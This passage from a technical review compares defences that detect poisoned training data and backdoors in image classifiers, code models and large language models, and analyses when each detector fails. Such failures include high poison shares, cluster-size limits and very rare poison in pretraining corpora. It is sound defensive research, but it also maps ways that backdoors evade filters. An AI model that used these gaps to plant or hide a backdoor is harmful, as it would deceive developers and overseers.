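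The choice of k matters when there are several poisoned images. Suppose five of them lie close together among ordinary stop signs. With k = 5, the neighbours of one poisoned image might be the other four and one stop sign. Most of its neighbours are then labelled "speed limit", so the filter keeps it. The filter might also drop a genuine stop sign whose five nearest neighbours are all poisoned. With k = 11, the poisoned image's neighbours are the other four and seven stop signs, so the filter drops it. The genuine stop sign has five poisoned neighbours and six genuine ones, so the filter keeps it.

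Poisoned images cannot outvote the clean neighbours if k is at least twice the number of poisoned images and the clean neighbours share one label. Peri and colleagues found that the clean neighbours usually do share a label, because features tend to group by class. The defender does not know the number of poisoned images but can set k high to be safe.

However, a very large k makes the filter remove clean images. With 50 images per class and k = 150, a stop sign's neighbours might include the other 49 stop signs and all 50 yield signs, so the filter would remove the stop sign. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. In their tests, the retrained model's accuracy fell slightly when k was more than twice the class size and sharply when it was more than four times.

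The vote can also fail if the chosen image belongs to a small class, because there are too few clean neighbours to outvote the poison. The filter became less reliable when that class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the others. Duplicating the images in small classes until all classes were the same size made the filter almost perfectly reliable again.

### Results with pretrained networks

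Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with networks pretrained on clean images, which the victim then fine-tuned on data containing poison. The first attack, Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision, used 16 sets of 50 poisoned images, and the filter used k = 5,000. The second attack, convex polytope, surrounds the chosen image with poisoned ones in feature space. It used 102 sets of five poisoned images, each in a fine-tuning set of about 500 images, and the filter used k = 50.

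The table compares Deep k-NN with three other filters. One removes the images furthest from their class centroid, the average of the class's features. Another, a one-class SVM, draws a boundary around each class and removes the images outside it.

| Filter | Poison found, feature collision | Clean data lost | Poison found, convex polytope | Clean data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
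| Distance to centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

No attack succeeded after Deep k-NN had filtered the data. The filter also removed a small percentage of the clean images, which came to roughly 300 for every set of 50 poisoned images in the feature collision test and about 21 for every set of five in the other test.

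The centroid filter relies on a weaker sign of poisoning. A poisoned speed-limit image has moved towards the stop signs and so away from the centroid of its own class, but an unusual clean image can be just as far away. The losses imply that the filter removed about 50 images per class in the feature collision test and five per class in the convex polytope test. These were the true numbers of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know. Even with this advantage, the filter missed half the poison in the feature collision attack.

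In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) compare each image with the centroids of all the classes and drop it if the closest one does not match its label. An odd-looking speed-limit sign therefore stays if it is still closer to the speed-limit centroid than to any other. They also describe each image by the mean and variance of its features at many depths of the network, because they expect an effective poison to resemble the other class throughout the network.

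Their tests used a fixed extractor and about 500 clean images, 50 per class. The attacker wanted particular photographs of frogs classified as ships. They tested feature collision, Bullseye Polytope (a stronger version of convex polytope) and gradient matching, which makes the poisoned images affect training much as the targeted photograph would if it had the wrong label. They counted only attacks that succeeded without a defence. After filtering, between 2.9% and 4.2% of these still succeeded on average, and the model's accuracy was almost the same as with clean data. The evidence covers only this pair of classes, and the filter needs a pretrained extractor.

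Deep k-NN did much worse in the same tests. Feature collision still succeeded 8% of the time, gradient matching 48% and Bullseye Polytope 66%. Much of this is probably because 14% of the dataset was poisoned, or about 70 images, and only 50 images were genuine frogs. If a poisoned image has the other 69 close by, the genuine frog images can't outvote them at any value of k.

### Results when training from scratch

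Two later papers tested Deep k-NN against 500 poisoned images in the full CIFAR-10 dataset, both with pretrained networks and with networks trained from scratch. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) proposes a defence that adds noise to the training images, then removes both the noise and the attacker's changes. *SAGE* proposes its own filter. The table shows both papers' results for Deep k-NN when the attacker could make changes of the same size.

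| Source | Attack | Training | Poison found | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* | Bullseye Polytope | Pretrained | 431 of 500 | 100% | 25% |
| *SAGE* | Bullseye Polytope | Pretrained | 176 of 500 | 100% | 0% |
| *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* | Gradient matching | From scratch | 31 of 500 | 65% | 3% |
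| *SAGE* | Gradient matching | From scratch | 39 of 500 | 95% | 10% |

The filter found less than a tenth of the poisoned images when the victim trained from scratch, partly because the attack, gradient matching, does not directly optimize them to be close to the chosen image in feature space. De Gaspari and colleagues point out that filters based on the last layer's features depend on that closeness.

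Yet the attacks mostly failed afterwards. Yang and colleagues found that only about 8% of the poisoned images matter when training from scratch. That would be 40 out of 500, and the 31 or 39 that the filter removed might include many of them. With a pretrained network, an attack that needs 90% of its poison could fail after losing a third of it. But that cannot explain why Bullseye Polytope still succeeded a quarter of the time after losing 431 images. The two papers used different settings, including the value of k, which was 500 in one and the class size in the other. The number of poisoned images found is evidently a poor guide to whether an attack will still work.

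The number of clean images wrongly flagged is also uncertain. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* reports 63 false positives for Bullseye Polytope and 464 for gradient matching. Each figure plus the corresponding number of poisoned images found is almost exactly 500, so these may be counts of poisoned images that were missed.

When Yang and colleagues tested Deep k-NN with training from scratch, it reduced the success rate of gradient matching only from 25% to 21%. Such differences are common. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that the results of poisoning attacks depend heavily on the test setup, so they built a standard benchmark.

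### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), a defence by Yang and colleagues, examines each example's gradient, which describes how the network's weights should change to fit that example better. Most speed-limit signs have similar gradients. An effective poisoned image must pull the model towards misclassifying the stop sign, so its gradient moves away from those of its class. Yang and colleagues argue that the gradient of each poisoned image also follows its own path, because each image started as a different photograph. For a time, the gradients of effective poisoned images are therefore far from one another as well as from those of clean images.

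EPIC trains normally for a few epochs and then, at regular intervals, does the following for each class:

1. choose a set of medoids, examples placed so that every other example has a gradient close to one of theirs;
2. assign every example to its nearest medoid;
3. drop each medoid that has no example assigned to it except itself.

Suppose the gradients of six examples are the single numbers 1, 1.1, 1.2, 5, 5.1 and 9. With three medoids, a good choice is 1.1, 5 and 9. The medoid at 1.1 has two other examples assigned to it, and the one at 5 has one. The medoid at 9 has none, so EPIC drops it. In practice, the medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data. Using more medoids leaves more examples alone in their clusters, so EPIC drops more.

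The next table gives results for gradient matching when Yang and colleagues trained from scratch for 40 epochs. EPIC used 10% of the data as medoids.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 min |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | 2 h 25 min |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 40 min |
| Activation Clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 31 min |
| EPIC | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 min |

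After 200 epochs of training, the attack succeeded 45% of the time without a defence and 2.3% with EPIC. With pretrained networks, EPIC reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1% when the feature extractor was fixed, and from 80% to 0% when the victim fine-tuned every layer. Accuracy did not fall in either case.

In *SAGE*'s later experiments with pretrained networks, EPIC removed about 9,200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, including between 374 and 481 of the 500 poisoned ones. When networks were trained from scratch, it removed about 20,000 images but fewer than 60 of the poisoned ones, whereas removing that many images at random would have caught about 200. Gradient matching still succeeded at most 10% of the time afterwards, down from at least 75%. That would fit Yang and colleagues' view that only a few poisoned images matter, but training on 40% less data may also have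 weakened the attack.

Removing so many examples hurts accuracy more when the dataset is small. In De Gaspari and colleagues' tests with about 500 clean images, EPIC stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 74% at the milder settings. Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-10, so they still had many images left after the removal.

### SCAn's test on dogs and fish

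SCAn scores how much better a class fits as two groups than as one. Tang and colleagues tried it on a task with only two classes, dogs and fish. They altered 70 pictures of dogs to have features like those of fish, blended a faint picture of a fish into each, and added them to the dog class. The dog class then scored far higher than the fish class, which Tang and colleagues count as a successful detection.

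This is weak evidence that SCAn would find poison in practice. The test gives one score per class and does not show how many of the 70 images SCAn would have identified, or how many clean dogs it would have flagged. SCAn's usual threshold cannot flag anything when there are only two classes. Dogs may also naturally vary more than fish, and the blended fish could have made these poisoned images easier to group than ones without a common element.

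### Starting from confirmed poison

A defender who has already identified a few poisoned images can search for others like them. *SAGE*'s filter uses 22 verified examples from the suspect dataset, with two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisoned images. It computes features with a network trained on a different dataset, so the poison cannot influence them. For every other image, it gives each verified example a weight that increases with its similarity to that image. If at least half the total weight falls on the two poisoned examples, the filter removes the image.

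The method found, on average, at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in each of the nine CIFAR-10 settings. These settings covered feature collision and Bullseye Polytope with pretrained networks, and gradient matching with training from scratch. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but the success rate of Bullseye Polytope still fell from 30% to 10%.

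The verified clean examples need to cover every class. When the experimenters picked them at random instead, the filter removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. Getting the two confirmed poisoned images may be harder, because professional annotators miss many poisoned images.

Accuracy after training from scratch fell from about 95% to 90%. Lost data is unlikely to be the main cause, because accuracy fell by as much in one setting where Deep k-NN had removed only about 205 of the 50,000 images. A difference in how the experimenters trained the models seems more likely.

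### Tracing poison from a misclassified image

Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *PIFC-CLD*, write that later attacks, including Bullseye Polytope, can evade Deep k-NN. Their own method starts after an attack has succeeded. If a model has classified a particular stop sign as a speed limit, the investigator:

1. takes the training images labelled "speed limit";
2. selects the k whose features are closest to those of the stop sign;
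3. splits them into two clusters with k-means;
4. flags the cluster whose centroid is closer to the stop sign.

Finding poison after an attack is much easier than screening a dataset in advance, because the investigator knows which image the attacker chose and which label the poison carries. On CIFAR-10, they need to search only one class of 5,000 images, and only the part of it near one point in feature space. Someone screening the data before training knows neither the image nor the label, so they have to check all 50,000 images for poison aimed at any possible input.

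Abomakhleb and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with Bullseye Polytope and report a precision of 99% and a recall of 95% at k = 25. There are several reasons to doubt these figures:

- The published pseudocode flags the cluster further from the misclassified image, which contradicts both the formula and the reasoning behind it.
- Poison made up 10% or 20% of the training data, whereas the other CIFAR-10 tests of this attack with 500 poisoned images used 1%. Even 10% of a single class would be 500 images. A method that examines 25 images could find at most 5% of those, so the recall must describe only the images it examined.
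- The poisoned model classified only 36.7% of ordinary test images correctly. A targeted attack should barely affect them, and in *SAGE*'s tests accuracy under Bullseye Polytope was about 95%. The experiment may therefore have involved a much cruder kind of poisoning.

They did not run Deep k-NN or any other filter on the same data, so the claim that their method performs better is based on figures from other work.

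The method also assumes that poison caused the error. A model with 95% accuracy makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 clean test images, and k-means would still return two clusters for each mistake, one closer to the misclassified image than the other. To tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, the investigator would need another test, such as retraining without the flagged images and checking whether the error disappears. Since a targeted attack changes the answer for only one or a few inputs, the error may go unnoticed until it has caused harm.

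## Text, code and language models

An image network usually computes one list of numbers per picture just before its output. A language model computes one list for every token (a word or part of a word), so the defender has to reduce each sequence to a single list before clustering or scoring it. Many language models also generate free text instead of choosing a class, so there are no class labels to group the examples by.

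### From a sequence to a single vector

Text classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, add a marker to the start of each text and predict the class from the marker's vector. If a trigger determines the predicted class, that vector must contain information about the trigger, as the last hidden layer does in an image network. In a generative model, each token's vector reflects only the text up to that point, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text.

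Averaging the vectors of all tokens is another option, but it can dilute the effect of a short trigger. If a review has 100 tokens and a one-token trigger shifts only its own vector, by 10 units, the average shifts by 0.1. In practice, the average usually shifts more, because the network mixes information between tokens.

Joining the token vectors end to end keeps all the information in them but makes the result depend on each token's position. Yang, Xu and colleagues did this with CodeBERT, a model trained on program code, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023). With 256 positions and about 750 numbers at each, the joined vector has over 190,000 entries. A trigger at the 10th token changes different entries from the same trigger at the 50th, so two poisoned programs may not have similar vectors.

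Without class labels, poison is also rarer in the group that the defender searches. If an attacker poisons 1% of a dataset with ten equal classes, poison makes up about 9% of the target class. Without classes, the defender has to search the whole dataset as one group, and the share is only 1%. By the rough minimum for spectral signatures, the poison must then lie about 10 standard deviations from the clean data, instead of 3.5, to produce the top direction. The clean examples also vary more, because every topic is in the same group.

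### CUBE: keeping the largest cluster of each label

Chen and colleagues had separated poisoned film reviews perfectly with k-means, but their trigger was a conspicuous made-up signature. In 2022, Cui, Yuan and colleagues, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, proposed a clustering defence that they also tested on triggers without any fixed words. Their method, CUBE, works as follows:

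1. train a classifier on the suspect data and record the last hidden state for each text;
2. reduce these vectors to ten dimensions with UMAP;
3. cluster them with HDBSCAN, the density-based algorithm that FLARE also uses;
4. keep only the largest cluster for each label, discard everything else, and retrain.

Suppose 3,800 reviews carry the label "negative". HDBSCAN puts 2,600 ordinary reviews in one cluster, 700 poisoned ones in another and 300 reviews of documentaries in a third, and leaves 200 as noise. CUBE keeps only the largest cluster, so it removes all the poison along with 500 genuine reviews. The defender needs no clean data or estimate of the amount of poison, but loses every natural subgroup except the largest. If the poison formed the largest cluster, CUBE would keep it.

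The main test used SST-2, whose training set has 6,920 sentences from film reviews, each with one of two labels. Cui and colleagues poisoned 10% of the sentences, choosing them regardless of their original label, so poisoned sentences made up roughly 18% of the target class. The last column of the table gives the attack success rate after a perfect filter.

| Trigger | No defence | CUBE | Perfect filter |
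|---|---|---|---|
| Rare letter strings such as "cf" | 100% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| A fixed sentence | 100% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| An unusual sentence structure | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Biblical style | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

The rates after a perfect filter are high because the triggers can cause errors even in a clean model. Rewriting a review in biblical style, for example, can change its meaning or confuse the model, and some of the resulting errors count as successful attacks. CUBE's result for that trigger is better than the perfect filter's, so differences of a few percentage points probably reflect chance.

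CUBE's clearest advantage was against the two triggers that rewrite the whole sentence. Both attacks still succeeded more than 80% of the time against four other defences, including some that look for suspicious words. These attacks left no suspicious word to find, but the classifier's features still reflected the structure or style it had learned to rely on. CUBE lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by about one percentage point at most.

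The method was less dependable on a dataset of hate speech. It cut the success rates of three attacks to between 5% and 10.5%, but the attack with the crudest trigger, rare letter strings, still succeeded 100% of the time. This was the only complete failure in twelve tests. On news articles, the success rates of all four attacks were within one percentage point of those with the perfect filter.

### Spectral scores and k-means on program code

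Yang and colleagues tested the older methods on models that take a Python function and either summarise it in a sentence or predict its name. They poisoned 5% of 300,000 training functions in three ways. The simplest trigger was a fixed piece of dead code, an "if" statement whose condition is never true. A variant used a different piece of dead code for each function. The third attack, their own, instead renamed each function's variables, choosing the new names separately for each function to push a model towards the attacker's output.

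The summaries and names are free text, so the defender scored the whole dataset as one group. Yang and colleagues also tried scoring with the top two or three singular vectors instead of one. This is usually done by adding up an example's squared projections on them. The table gives recall when the defender removed 1.5 times as many functions as the attacker had poisoned.

| Task | Trigger | One vector | Two vectors | Three vectors |
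|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Fixed dead code | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Summary | Varied dead code | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Summary | Renamed variables | 15.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Name | Fixed dead code | 86.5% | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| Name | Varied dead code | 42.5% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Name | Renamed variables | 41.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |

(The published formula divides by the number of functions removed. That ratio could not exceed 67% here, so the figures must be recall.)

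Adding a vector made the largest difference for varied dead code in the naming task. There, the direction of greatest variance probably reflected a natural difference between functions, such as their length, with the trigger's direction second. But an extra direction helps only if it captures the trigger. Otherwise it adds natural variation to every score, which may be why recall on renamed variables fell from 15.4% to 2.8% in the summary task. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether an extra direction will help.

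The defender always removes 22,500 functions, so lower recall means removing more clean ones. At 99.3% recall, about 7,600 of the removed functions are clean, or 2.7% of the clean data. At 2.4% recall, about 22,100 are clean, or 7.8%.

Detection became unreliable when less of the data was poisoned. In the naming task, recall on varied dead code was 91% with 5% of the data poisoned, 22% with 1% and zero with 0.5%. Recall on fixed dead code fell from 93% with 5% poisoned to 48% with 0.5%. Several of the published percentages are consistent with counts out of about 64 or 125, so the tests at the lower rates may have involved few poisoned functions.

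Activation Clustering did badly because it grouped the poisoned functions with a large part of the clean data. Yang and colleagues joined the token vectors end to end, reduced them to three dimensions with PCA and split the whole dataset in two with k-means. When 5% of the functions in the summary task were poisoned with varied dead code, the smaller cluster held 42% of all functions, and 12% of that cluster was poisoned. That is about 5% of the dataset, or practically all the poison. With fixed dead code, the smaller cluster held 46% of the functions and no poison. Discarding the smaller cluster would therefore remove about 39% of the clean functions in the first case, and nearly half of them in the second while leaving all the poison in the dataset.

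### Gradients instead of hidden states

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, looked for a better signal than hidden states in models that answer questions in free text. Their method, GraCeFul, clusters gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the network's weights. For the output layer, which turns each hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the gradient is

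G = Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ

Here hₜ is the hidden state at position t, pₜ lists the model's probability for each possible next token, and yₜ has a 1 for the actual next token and 0 for the others. A token that the model predicts well adds almost nothing to the sum, while one it predicts poorly adds a lot.

The poisoned answers in Wu and colleagues' experiments were correct answers followed by an invitation to click on a malicious link. A model that has not yet trained on this data does not expect a link after the answer to a trivia question, so each poisoned example should add similar large terms to its gradient. The defender can therefore use the original model and does not have to create a backdoored one first. For each example, they:

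1. compute the gradient of the output layer;
2. apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the table of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves, and keep the slowest 1/64;
3. reduce the result to 32 numbers with PCA.

They then merge similar examples step by step until two clusters remain, and discard the smaller one.

A newer method scores each gradient by itself. It comes from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, and measures how evenly a gradient spreads over different directions. The defender computes the 16 largest singular values of the gradient matrix (after cutting the matrix down to 1/64 of its size), divides each by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and calculates

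H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

The score is close to 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all are equal. For example, with four singular values instead of 16, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would score 0.12, and four equal shares would score 1. GradSentry flags examples that score above a threshold, which it places in the dip between the two peaks of the score distribution, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip.

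Zhao and colleagues compared CUBE, GraCeFul and GradSentry on Llama-2-7B, using four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each. They poisoned 10% of each dataset. The table shows the results with rare letter strings as the trigger. The false positive rates (FPR) were calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

| Dataset | CUBE, recall | CUBE, FPR | GraCeFul, recall | GraCeFul, FPR | GradSentry, recall | GradSentry, FPR |
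|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 20% | 88.5% | 0% | 100% | 8.9% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 100% | <0.1% |
| CoQA | 100% | 44% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 100% | 9% | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 0.6% |

CUBE found the poison but also discarded up to 44% of the clean data. In Wu and colleagues' plots of the hidden states, the clean examples formed two clusters far apart, and so did the poisoned ones. This may explain the loss, because without class labels, a rule that keeps only the largest cluster discards the other clean one. In their own tests on WebQA, accuracy fell from about 47% to 38% after filtering with CUBE, but only to about 46% with GraCeFul.

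GraCeFul avoids false positives only when the data contains poison, because it always splits the data into two clusters and discards the smaller one. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on clean data, it discarded 48% of WebQA and 22% of CoQA. GradSentry discarded 11% of WebQA and less than 1% of the other three datasets. GraCeFul also fails when most of the data is poisoned, since the smaller cluster is then the clean one. GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% for every poisoned fraction from 1% to 90%.

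### What the gradient scores may be measuring

Zhao and colleagues attribute the high scores to the poisoned example's double task of preserving normal behaviour and teaching the response to the trigger. The score may also partly measure the length of the answer, which would be a simpler explanation. In the formula for G, each token adds a rank-one matrix, so a gradient cannot have more non-zero singular values than there are tokens in the sum. If the training loss covers only the answer, an answer of seven tokens can score at most log 7 / log 16, or 0.70. On three of the datasets, the thresholds that best separated the two groups were about 0.75. Correct answers in these datasets are often just a name or a date, while every poisoned answer has an extra phrase.

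The results fit this reading. Recall barely changed whether the trigger was a letter string, a sentence or a biblical style, and the poisoned answer was the same in each case. Zhao and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by adding harmless sentences to the question and shortening the correct part of the answer. They kept the malicious ending, and GradSentry still found every poisoned example. A defender could find that ending with less computation by searching for repeated phrases. These experiments provide little evidence about the harder case of a backdoor whose answers are as long and as varied as the clean ones, such as one that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

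Results also depend on the choice of layer. Zhao and colleagues' detector had an F1 score of 99.8% with gradients from the output layer, but with gradients from most of the middle layers they tried, its automatic threshold flagged all or nearly all of the data. Wu and colleagues similarly found that using gradients from the last layer worked, while using those from the first layer left the backdoor in place.

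Zhao and colleagues found similar score distributions in six other models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. All these tests used supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model on example questions and answers. They did not cover pretraining or training on people's preferences between answers.

### 250 documents in a pretraining corpus

During pretraining, a model learns from a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added poisoned documents to the pretraining data to plant a backdoor that made models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Across 72 training runs, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also barely changed the number of poisoned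 examples needed.

A defence that depends on the share of poison therefore gets weaker as datasets grow. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so they contributed 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus. If the defender cuts the corpus into pieces of that length, about 250 of the 155 million pieces are poisoned.

Scores based on the variance of the whole corpus have almost no chance of detecting poison at a share of 1.6 per million. If e is the poisoned share and D is the difference between the poisoned and clean averages, the poison adds e(1 − e)|D|² to the variance. To add as much variance as clean text already has in its top direction, the poison would have to lie nearly 800 standard deviations from the clean average, compared with 10 at a share of 1%. The distance that guarantees separation is over 1,900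 standard deviations. Whitening gives only limited help, because a poisoned group 20 standard deviations away would raise the variance in its direction from 1 to 1.0006, and ordinary irregularities in web text could easily cause a larger difference. Splitting the corpus into two clusters would divide it by something like language or subject.

Local methods are better suited because they depend on the number of similar examples nearby. If the features group the 250 poisoned documents closely, each has 249 near neighbours however large the corpus is, which is enough for DBSCAN to find a cluster when its minimum is set to 20 points. But the web has many other groups of that size, such as copies of the same licence or product template, so the defender would get a very long list of clusters and need a further test to find the malicious one. Comparing pieces in random batches of 2,048, as in the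 CLIP detector, would make the poison look isolated instead, because only about one batch in 300 would contain any, but pages on unusual subjects would also look isolated.

Scoring each piece separately avoids these comparisons. At the 20 to 50 milliseconds per example that Zhao and colleagues report, 155 million pieces would take roughly 900 to 2,200 hours on the same hardware, and considerably more in practice because their examples were much shorter. False positives are a larger obstacle to identifying an attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the defender would flag about 155,000 clean pieces along with any of the 250 poisoned ones that were detected. Discarding everything flagged would remove only about 0.1% of the pretraining data, but it would help only if the poisoned pieces were included.

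A filter might not need to find every poisoned document. This attack failed with 100 documents, so removing 150 of the 250 could have stopped it. But an attacker who expected a filter could plant more. If the filter had 90% recall, planting 2,500 documents would leave 250 in place, and the 2,500 would still make up only 0.0016% of the corpus.

Methods that rely on the features of a backdoored model require the defender to pretrain twice, once to find the poison and again on the cleaned data. A small model might be enough for the first step, since 250 poisoned documents also compromised the 600-million-parameter model, but Souly and colleagues trained that model on far less text than their larger ones. They did not test any filters and left data filtering to future work. Their poisoned documents contained long runs of random tokens, which a simple check for unpredictable text would probably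 catch. The same check would not detect a backdoor that teaches fluent but harmful answers.

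## How the share of poison in a class changes detection

Very rare poison is hard to find in a network's features, but poison that makes up a large share of a class can be hard to find too. When half the examples with a label are poisoned, a detector that looks for a suspicious minority can fail even if the poisoned and clean examples are far apart.

### From the dataset's rate to a class's share

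Researchers usually state the amount of poison as a fraction p of the whole dataset, but most of the detectors search one class at a time. If the attacker relabels examples from other classes as the target class, poison makes up p/(q + p) of that class, where q is the class's original fraction of the dataset.

CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so each class's share of the dataset, q, is 10%. Poisoning rates, p, of 1%, 5% and 10% of the dataset then make 9%, 33% and 50% of the target class poison. With 100 equal classes, a rate of 1% already gives a share of 50%. Clean-label poison is in the target class from the start, so its share is p/q, and a rate of 5% on CIFAR-10 gives a share of 50%. The detection problems in two papers may therefore be very different even if both poison the same fraction of their data.

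### Forty runs on X-rays and photographs

Tamang measured the effect in 40 training runs, five for each combination of two datasets and four poisoning rates (0%, 1%, 5% and 10%). The datasets were CIFAR-10 and a set of 4,708 small chest X-rays, labelled as showing pneumonia or not. The trigger was a white three-by-three-pixel square near one corner, and the poisoned X-rays were labelled as not showing pneumonia. Before poisoning, 1,214 X-rays (26% of the set) had that label, so poison made up only 28% of the class even at the 10% rate.

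Tamang ran Activation Clustering and spectral signatures separately, then combined them. The combined score is the average of an image's spectral rank within its class, from 0 to 1, and its clustering flag, which is 0 or 1.

| Dataset | Rate | Poison share | Attack success | Clustering recall | Spectral AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
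| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

In the last row, the backdoor works almost every time, but clustering finds none of the poison and the spectral score is little better than guessing. The two detectors probably fail for different reasons.

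### The size limit on clusters

Tamang's rule never flags a cluster that holds more than 35% of its class. The code released with Activation Clustering used the same limit earlier and treated any smaller cluster as poison, according to *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a paper on backdoors in malware classifiers.

When poison makes up 50% of the class, a correct split produces two clusters of equal size, so the rule flags neither. Tamang did not check how k-means divided the target class in these runs. K-means may well have separated the poison correctly, since it found 96% of the poison at a 33% share.

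If k-means separates the groups perfectly, the poisoned cluster stays within the limit only while p is at most 0.35/0.65, or about 54%, of q. That allows a dataset rate of up to 13.9% on the X-rays and 5.4% on CIFAR-10, so the 5% attack on CIFAR-10 was barely low enough. With 100 classes of equal size, the highest rate would be 0.54%.

A higher limit would flag more clean classes, and the current one already raised false alarms in two of the five runs on clean CIFAR-10, flagging 3.46% and 3.00% of the images. Tamang could not explain why the other three runs had none. If each alarm came from a single class, the smaller clusters held 34.6% and 30.0% of their classes. The first figure is barely within the limit, so small differences in training may decide whether a run raises an alarm.

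A lower limit would not solve the problem either. A class with a 33.3% poison share lies between those two clean splits, so any limit that catches it also flags the clean class that split 30/70. The defender needs a test that does not depend on cluster size, such as exclusionary reclassification, which trains a new network without the suspect cluster.

### Why the spectral scores may tie

The spectral score has no size limit, and Tamang does not explain why it failed. The scoring formula may explain the failure, but nobody has checked this on these runs.

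Let f be the share of a class's images that are poisoned, and d the distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned images. The class average lies fd from the clean average and (1 − f)d from the poisoned one. If the top direction points from one group to the other, clean images therefore score about (fd)² and poisoned images about ((1 − f)d)², a poisoned-to-clean ratio of ((1 − f)/f)². For the three CIFAR-10 attacks, this ratio is 100, 4 and 1. At a share of one half, the two groups are equally far from the class average on opposite sides, and squaring removes the sign that distinguishes them.

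Because images vary within each group, the scores of clean and poisoned images start to overlap before the poison makes up half the class. Suppose both groups follow equally wide bell curves along the top direction, with averages six standard deviations apart. A cut midway between the averages would misplace only about 0.1% of the images, but the AUROC of the squared scores within the class would fall from above 0.999 at a 9% poison share to 0.92 at 33% and exactly 0.5 at 50%. Tamang's slightly higher 0.545 could mean that one group was more spread out than the other.

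When poison makes up more than half of a class, the clean images should get the higher scores, because the class average lies close to the poison. *ASSET* (2023), which proposes its own detector, includes tests with half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, so that poison makes up about 83% of the target class. Spectral signatures found 68% of the poison when the trigger was a patch and 62% when it was an overlaid picture. The main tests removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned. The same quota here would be 37,500 of the 50,000 images, and removing that many at random would have caught 75% of the poison. By that comparison, spectral signatures did worse than chance, which is consistent with clean images getting the higher scores.

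SPECTRE found 99% and 96% of the poison in the same two tests, possibly because its implementation in *ASSET* used 1,000 clean images. Measuring distances from the average of trusted clean images, instead of the average of the whole class, gives poisoned images high scores whatever their share of the class. But the results for these tests do not include false positives, and a defender can find most of the poison by discarding most of the dataset, including clean images.

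According to *ASSET*, detection may also fail at high poison rates because more poison brings the clean and poisoned features closer together. Tamang's clustering results on CIFAR-10 give this little support, since recall rose from 91.6% to 96.0% as the poisoned share rose from 9% to 33%. When the share is one half, the size limit makes it impossible to tell what k-means found.

### A ceiling on the spectral AUROC

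The table also understates how well the spectral score worked at lower shares of poison. Raw scores from different classes are not comparable, so Tamang replaced each with its percentile rank within its class. Every class then has a top 10%, whether or not it contains poison. Even if every poisoned image scores higher than every clean image in its class, some clean images from other classes will rank equally high, so the AUROC over the whole dataset cannot reach 1.

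Tamang does not mention this ceiling, but it follows from the ranking. Take CIFAR-10 at a 10% rate, where the target class has 5,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images. With perfect separation, the poisoned images occupy the upper half of the ranks, so their average rank is 75%. They outrank all 5,000 clean images in their own class and, on average, 75% of the 40,000 clean images in the other classes. The highest possible AUROC is

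(5,000 × 1 + 40,000 × 0.75) / 45,000 = 0.778

In general, the ceiling is 1 − wf/2, where w is the fraction of clean images outside the target class. The measured AUROC equals wf/2 + (1 − wf)a, where a is the AUROC within the target class, so we can solve for a. The table shows both calculations.

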